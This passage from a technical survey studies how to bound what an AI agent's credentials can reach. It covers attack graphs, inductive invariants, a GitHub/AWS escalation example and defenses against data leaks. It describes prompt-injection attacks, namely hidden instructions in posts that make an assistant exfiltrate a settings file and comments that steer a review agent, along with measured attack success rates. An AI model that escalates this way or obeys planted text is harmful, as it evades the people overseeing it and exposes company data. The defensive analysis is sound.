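The evidence for greater speed is good. Microsoft observed intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours, and AISI measured a complete attack on a hardened network in a little over five hours. These figures are from the fastest cases, so they are reasonable for planning response times but a poor estimate of the average.

There is strong evidence that attacks are being attempted at greater scale, but weaker evidence that breaches have increased too. Storm-0940 tried to sign in to thousands of tenants and mostly failed, but it still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Swiss, Italian and German alerts also describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. The agencies may have relied on some of the same reports, so their agreement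 is weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be.

There is almost no field evidence that agents discover new edge types. CISA says that agents do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities attackers target. An investigator might not recognise a new edge type, but most of the escalation steps in the FBI's notice were well known.

Controlled work gives more reason to expect such discoveries. The researcher who presented at fwd:cloudsec had already used AI to find new escalation paths in AWS. Zero Energy is less direct evidence, because a path can surprise a network's designers even if every edge is of a known type. The models that solved Zero Energy are much stronger than the cheap ones most ARTEX users run, so attackers may gain this ability as cheap models improve.

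Faster attacks and new edge types cause different problems for a company that gives an agent a credential. Faster attacks make obscure paths more likely to be used and leave less time to revoke the credential, but they do not increase its authority, which already includes every path that works. A new edge type means that the company had underestimated that authority, and a faster response would not correct the estimate.

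## Bounding what an AI agent's credential can reach

A company that gives an agent a credential would like to say that the agent can reach at most some set $S$ of principals and permissions, and that nothing in $S$ gives access to the customer records. A search that finds no path to the records doesn't justify this claim, because the search may have missed an edge. The claim needs five premises.

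| Premise | Best current support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis counts every credential the agent can read | Tools that list the credentials stored by AI programs | Passwords in documents, messages and program settings |
| It includes every operation that passes on control | Edge lists and rule templates | Operations that nobody has recognised as dangerous |
| It includes every connected system | Graphs that join directories, clouds and GitHub | Vendors' systems and unmodelled links |
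| The configuration does not change unseen | Checks before a policy change, repeated scans | Changes between scans |
| The software enforces its own rules | Proofs for some small programs, tests for the rest | Flaws such as the one Mollema found in Entra ID |

An agent can often read more credentials than the one it was given. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes a tool that maps the credentials of AI programs and of the servers they use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. One readable location can hold many credentials. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a GitHub secret scanner, which looks for passwords left in code, whose findings led to several platforms. An agent that could read those findings would have an edge in the attack graph to each platform.

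AWSHound can show who may read a stored secret but not what the secret gives access to, because it never fetches the value. Its path searches follow only 36 of its 156 kinds of edge, and reading a secret is not among them. SpecterOps excluded it to avoid claiming that every secret gives its reader a new identity. To get an upper bound, someone has to inspect each secret the agent can read or assume that it gives access to something important. Missing data can also make the computed set too small. AWSHound resolves unknown conditions in the attacker's favour, but it draws no edge to an encryption key if it cannot read the key's policy.

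The third premise is only as reliable as the list of links. SpecterOps says BloodHound Enterprise can follow paths between platforms when the connecting relationships are "present and modeled".

*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) points out that most policy checkers need a finished policy. It proposes checking for properties that would hold under any later extension of the policy, which would make the fourth premise much weaker. A company can also rescan regularly. AWSHound processed an organisation of over 500 AWS accounts, with about 10.5 million edges, in roughly 15 minutes, so several scans a day are practical. However, an agent could make a change and use it between scans.

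The fifth premise can be proved for some small programs. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* (2020) does this for microkernels, the small cores of some operating systems. No comparable proof seems to exist for all of AWS or Entra ID, so any bound there depends on the provider's software working as described.

### Proving a bound

The standard proof method is an *inductive invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break. Let $\sigma$ be a state of all the connected systems, including their policies. Let $\psi(\sigma)$ mean that the agent controls nothing outside $S$ and that the settings that keep it there are still in place. The analyst proves two statements:

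$$\text{Init}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \psi(\sigma) \qquad\qquad \psi(\sigma) \land \text{Step}(\sigma,\sigma') \Rightarrow \psi(\sigma')$$

$\text{Step}$ covers every operation a principal in $S$ can perform, and the fourth premise covers changes by everyone else. The analyst chooses an $S$ that contains the agent, then shows that no principal in $S$ can bring in anything from outside. If no single step can break the property, no series of steps can, so the analyst doesn't have to list sequences of requests.

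Armando and Ranise (2010), in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, studied systems in which administrators assign people to roles under fixed rules. They proved that a program can always decide whether a property of a certain logical form is an inductive invariant, even when the number of users and roles isn't fixed. A proof therefore still holds after new staff or agents are added. They also say that the check takes much less computation than a full search backward from the forbidden state. But in their model only role assignments can change, whereas an agent in AWS might also change what a role permits.

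A failed check doesn't prove that the agent can escape. Suppose the property is "the agent is not in the Finance role", and anyone in Payroll may join Finance. The check fails because the property allows a state in which the agent is in Payroll, even if the agent could never reach that state. The stronger property "the agent is in neither Finance nor Payroll" may pass. If you can't think of a stronger property, Armando and Ranise suggest running the backward search, which can determine whether the agent can reach Finance.

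The smallest set that passes is the fixed point that methods like TAC's compute, but any larger set that passes is also a valid bound. A company can therefore choose a set $S$ with a simple border, such as an entire test account in AWS. An unmodelled edge between two principals in that account doesn't invalidate the bound, since both are already in $S$. Only edges that leave the account can invalidate it, and there may be few of them.

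### A graph to propose the set and a solver to test it

An analyst can get a first version of $S$ from a graph search that starts at the agent's account. For each principal in $S$, the analyst then writes a limit $Q$ that allows only requests known to keep control inside $S$. A solver checks whether the principal's policies allow any request that $Q$ does not, as in Zelkova's comparisons. If there is no such request, the principal can't extend control beyond $S$. If the solver finds one, the analyst either adds to $S$ whatever the request gains control of or withdraws the permission, then tests again. The process ends when every check passes or when $S$ includes something the company wanted to protect. If the solver returns "unknown", the analyst has to assume that the principal can extend control beyond $S$.

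The solver can find crossings that the graph cannot contain. If a policy lets the agent assume any role whose name starts with `test-`, a scan draws edges only to the matching roles that exist at the time, but the solver also covers matching roles that somebody might create later.

Writing $Q$ as a list of reviewed operations is safer than writing it as a list of dangerous ones, because an unfamiliar operation then counts as a crossing until someone has reviewed it. A list of reviewed operations would probably not have caught BadSuccessor, though, since the right to create objects in a directory was familiar and looked harmless.

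The check must also account for what members of $S$ can do in combination. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) argues that ordinary reachability can't represent actions that need several approvals or powers at once, and that diagrams of normal workflows leave out the power to reconfigure the system. If one account in $S$ has one of the two replication rights in Active Directory and another account has the other, the agent holds both.

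No published tool appears to run the whole loop across several systems, so a company would have to assemble it from parts.

### A bound across three systems

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in code stored in a GitHub repository. The agent may create working branches (separate copies of the code) but may not change the main branch without an employee's approval. A build service runs a job for every branch, following the script in that branch. The company's AWS account has a test role, which can only read and write test files, and a deployment role, which can create other roles. The company wants to prevent the agent from using the deployment role.

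The build jobs don't need a stored AWS password. Astrix Security's *subjugation hijacking cloud identities by recycling namespaces in global oidc issuers* explains that a job requests a signed token from GitHub that names the repository, branch, and other details. AWS verifies the signature, checks those details against the conditions in the role's trust policy, and issues short-lived credentials.

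In this company, the deployment role's trust policy names the right repository but has a wildcard in place of the branch. WorkOS gives an example of such a policy and warns that it admits anyone who can get a branch into the repository. The graph has eight nodes:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | Can write to | Working branches |
| Working branches | Set the commands of | Working-branch jobs |
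| Working-branch jobs | Can assume | Test role |
| Working-branch jobs | Can assume | Deployment role |
| Main branch | Sets the commands of | Main-branch jobs |
| Main-branch jobs | Can assume | Deployment role |
| Deployment role | Can create and assume | Administrator role |

The search from the agent's account reaches, in order, the working branches, their jobs, the test and deployment roles, and the administrator role. That is six of the eight nodes, and the administrator role controls everything in the AWS account.

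The company had hoped the set would contain only the agent's account, the working branches, their jobs and the test role. The border check fails at one step, where a working-branch job assumes the deployment role. Separate reviews of GitHub and AWS could easily miss this, because the GitHub rule protecting the main branch is in place and the AWS trust policy admits only the company's own repository. Finding the path requires knowing both that the agent can write to other branches and that AWS accepts tokens from them.

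The company changes the trust policy so that the deployment role accepts tokens only from the main branch. This removes the edge from the working-branch jobs to the deployment role, and a new search returns exactly the four nodes. The company still has to check each member of the set to turn this result into a bound.

| Member of $S$ | What would break the bound | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
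| Agent's account | Changing the main branch or its protection rule | An employee must approve changes, and only administrators can edit the rule |
| Working branches | A main-branch job that runs code from them | Main-branch jobs run only code from the main branch |
| Working-branch jobs | Assuming another role or reading a useful secret | Every other role's trust policy refuses them, and they receive no secrets |
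| Test role | Editing a policy, creating a credential or running code under another role | Its permissions cover only test files |

The company would have to verify the facts in the right-hand column. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) warns that branch protections can look correct and still permit more than intended, and that someone who controls a workflow may be able to reach secrets indirectly. If any entry is wrong, the bound is false even if the search still returns four nodes.

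### Authority through text

In the example, the main branch stays outside $S$ only because an employee must approve changes to it. Suppose the company gives this job to a second AI agent, which reads each proposed change and can approve it. The first agent could write a code comment that persuades the second to approve something harmful, even though no permission connects the two agents. If this works, the first agent controls the main branch and can use it to reach the deployment and administrator roles. A cautious analyst would therefore add the review agent to $S$, and the set would grow from four nodes to all nine.

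A human reviewer can also be deceived, and the employee may approve hundreds of changes a month. Leaving people out of $S$ assumes something about their behaviour, as it did in the original safety question. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, and that only 49% can audit every agent action.

The review agent in this example is a *confused deputy*, a program that somebody with less access induces to use its greater access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the case precisely. Let $R$ contain every pair of a principal and a resource that the principal may access. When an agent accesses a resource $x$ for a user, it acts as a confused deputy if

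$$(\text{user}, x) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent}, x) \in R$$

Analysis tools can find some of these cases by reading agents' settings. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* describes agents that act with their maker's credentials no matter who is using them. If such an agent also accepts anonymous users, anyone with the link may be able to use its maker's access. A graph can include an edge for this, but it is much harder to find every document, ticket or message through which one agent might influence another.

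*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes an *influence graph*, which links agents that share resources or send each other messages. The paper says that a link only shows that a configuration deserves review, not that an attack would succeed. The absence of links is more useful to an analyst who wants an upper bound. If no chain of links leads from one agent to another, the first can't steer the second, as long as the graph includes every resource they share. In a company where agents read the same chat channel, few pairs would probably lack a link.

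An agent may also read instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or an email. These instructions increase the number of people who can use $S$, but they do not enlarge $S$, since the bound already assumes that the agent does everything it can. If the bug-fixing agent reads public bug reports, the company should ask whether it would give everyone on the internet access to those four nodes.

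*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking an assistant for recent posts about a conference. One post contains hidden instructions to read a settings file and email it to the attacker. The assistant uses one tool to fetch the posts, a second to read the file and a third to send the email. Each use is within its permissions, and the attacker never accesses the user's computer directly.

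Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%) could be used in such an attack. Many of these tools are presumably harmless alone, because reading files and sending email are ordinary functions. The danger depends on which tools a company gives the same agent, so the share of real agents vulnerable to the attack could be much lower or much higher than 8.7%.

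### Tracking data through tool calls

A bound on control doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the attacker receives data without controlling any principal. The analyst also has to know where information can flow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom, and one of where content came from and where it can go. The system would consult both before each tool call. The first graph shows whether the agent may send email, and the second shows whether a stranger's post prompted the request.

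Some of the analysis can happen before an agent runs. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents a program that reads the code of MCP servers and traces how requests reach sensitive operations and how outside content reaches a tool's output. Its results could supply edges for an influence graph. But a server's code can't show which tools an agent will combine, because the language model selects them during the task.

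Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, therefore track the data while the agent works. Their program sits between the agent and its tools and gives every piece of data a *budget*, the set of places it may still go. When a tool $t$ combines inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into an output $y$, the new budget is

$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the most that the tool's output may ever do. In their example, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public news. The salaries may only appear on the user's screen, while the news may also go out over the internet. The intersection contains only the screen, so the program blocks the agent from sending the summary to an outside address.

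Jiang and colleagues prove that if their program allows data to go somewhere without a special exemption, data from every contributing source was allowed to go there from the start. This is another inductive invariant, because it holds when data enters the system and intersecting sets of allowed destinations can never add one.

They tested the program with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. Without the program, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. The remaining attacks used scripts and shell commands to move data where the program couldn't observe it, so they don't contradict the theorem, which covers only data the program can observe.

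The results also depend on who writes the file that each tool needs to state where its data may go. In a separate test, the program blocked every attack when experts had written these files, but only 27.3% of attacks when the files were naive. The second premise matters here too, because a sound rule gives little protection if the list of operations is wrong.

The rule can also be too strict. Once an agent has read the salaries, the program treats anything the agent writes later as if it might contain them. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, the program wrongly intervened 45% of the time. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

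Other designs keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing and checks where each value came from before a tool call. An extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that text from a tool never enters the receiving agent's instructions. SafeFlow uses a language model to label risks, so it is unsuitable for proving a bound unless someone can show that the model never misses a risk.

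Separation would help with the assistant that fetches posts, because its plan doesn't need to depend on the posts' content. It would help less with the review agent, whose approval has to depend on the text it reads.

### How much access agents have to spare

Companies usually grant far more permissions than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had excess privileges, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. These figures measure permissions rather than authority, so a workflow with one harmless extra permission probably counts the same as one that could take over the repository.

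Agents that use an employee's account inherit that person's excess permissions. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* describes a 2026 study of 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of 1,500 each. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 18% of respondents based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. More often, access depended on predefined rules, a shared account or the permissions of the person making the request.

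Giving each agent a separate identity makes its reach easier to bound because the analysis starts with only the permissions that agent needs. With a shared account, the analyst has to include the permissions of every agent and person who uses it. However, each agent then adds an identity to manage. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that organisations already have an average of 109 machine identities per human identity, and that far fewer organisations can define what their agents can access than can explain what the agents are for. Separate identities also do little to isolate agents that share a credential, as agents under one Entra blueprint do.

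### Limits that keep a bound true

A permissions boundary in AWS can remove an escalation path without anyone editing the policy that created it. In an example from SpecterOps, a deployment role's policy lets it create functions and assign any role to them, so the role could run code as an administrator. The role's boundary allows creating functions but doesn't include assigning roles. AWS permits only what both the policy and the boundary allow, so the escalation fails even though no statement denies role assignment.

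The boundary also supports the fourth premise. If a colleague later attaches a broader policy to the agent's role, the boundary still applies, so the bound holds even if nobody reviewed the change. The bound fails if the agent can remove the boundary or create a role that lacks one, so the border check has to cover both operations.

Organisation-wide denials protect many accounts in the same way and are harder for an agent to remove, because it would first have to reach the account that manages the organisation. They can also block legitimate work in all of those accounts, so a company might use them for only a few operations that no agent should ever perform, such as changing the trust policy of an administrator role.

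A short credential lifetime limits an agent only if the agent can't renew the credential or create another that lasts longer. In the 2025 breach, the attackers used temporary AWS credentials to create a permanent administrator role. Short lifetimes still help when a key leaks, but ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that enterprises leave powerful keys unchanged for months or years.

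Some newer designs narrow a credential each time one agent passes work to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the agent at position $i$ in a chain the scope

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

which contains only what both the previous agent's scope and the new agent's role allow. The infrastructure calculates this, so an agent can't widen its own scope. *AgentCap* (2026) uses signed permissions that work only for one agent in one session and that specify the action, resource, lifetime and budget. It reduced attack success to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on two standard tests of planted instructions. Zero successes on fixed tests is good evidence but not a bound, because an attacker can try something the tests don't contain.

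Narrowing also limits only the permissions that agents pass to one another. If a narrow permission lets the last agent edit a build script, that agent can still use the script to do anything the build service can do.

Withholding the right to edit policies and create credentials is probably the most useful single restriction. An agent without that right can't remove a denial or use many of the ways to escalate in AWS, though it may regain the right if it can run code as another principal. After the 2025 breach, Google Cloud advised companies to remove standing permissions to create roles and attach policies, and to grant them only after a second approval or for a limited time. In the three-system example, a second approval would protect the company even if an employee had approved a bad change, because the deployment role could no longer create an administrator role by itself. It would also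 delay any deployment that needs a new role.

Companies could avoid much of this work if a program could calculate the smallest set of permissions for each task, but current models do this badly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it did not. There may also be no single correct answer, because *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have several minimal grants, none of which contains another. For example, an agent could deliver a weekly report either by emailing the finance team or by writing to its shared folder. Each option needs only one permission, so counting permissions gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing reachable sets might favor email if a program with administrator rights runs every script saved in that folder, since an agent that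 can write to the folder could then use those rights.
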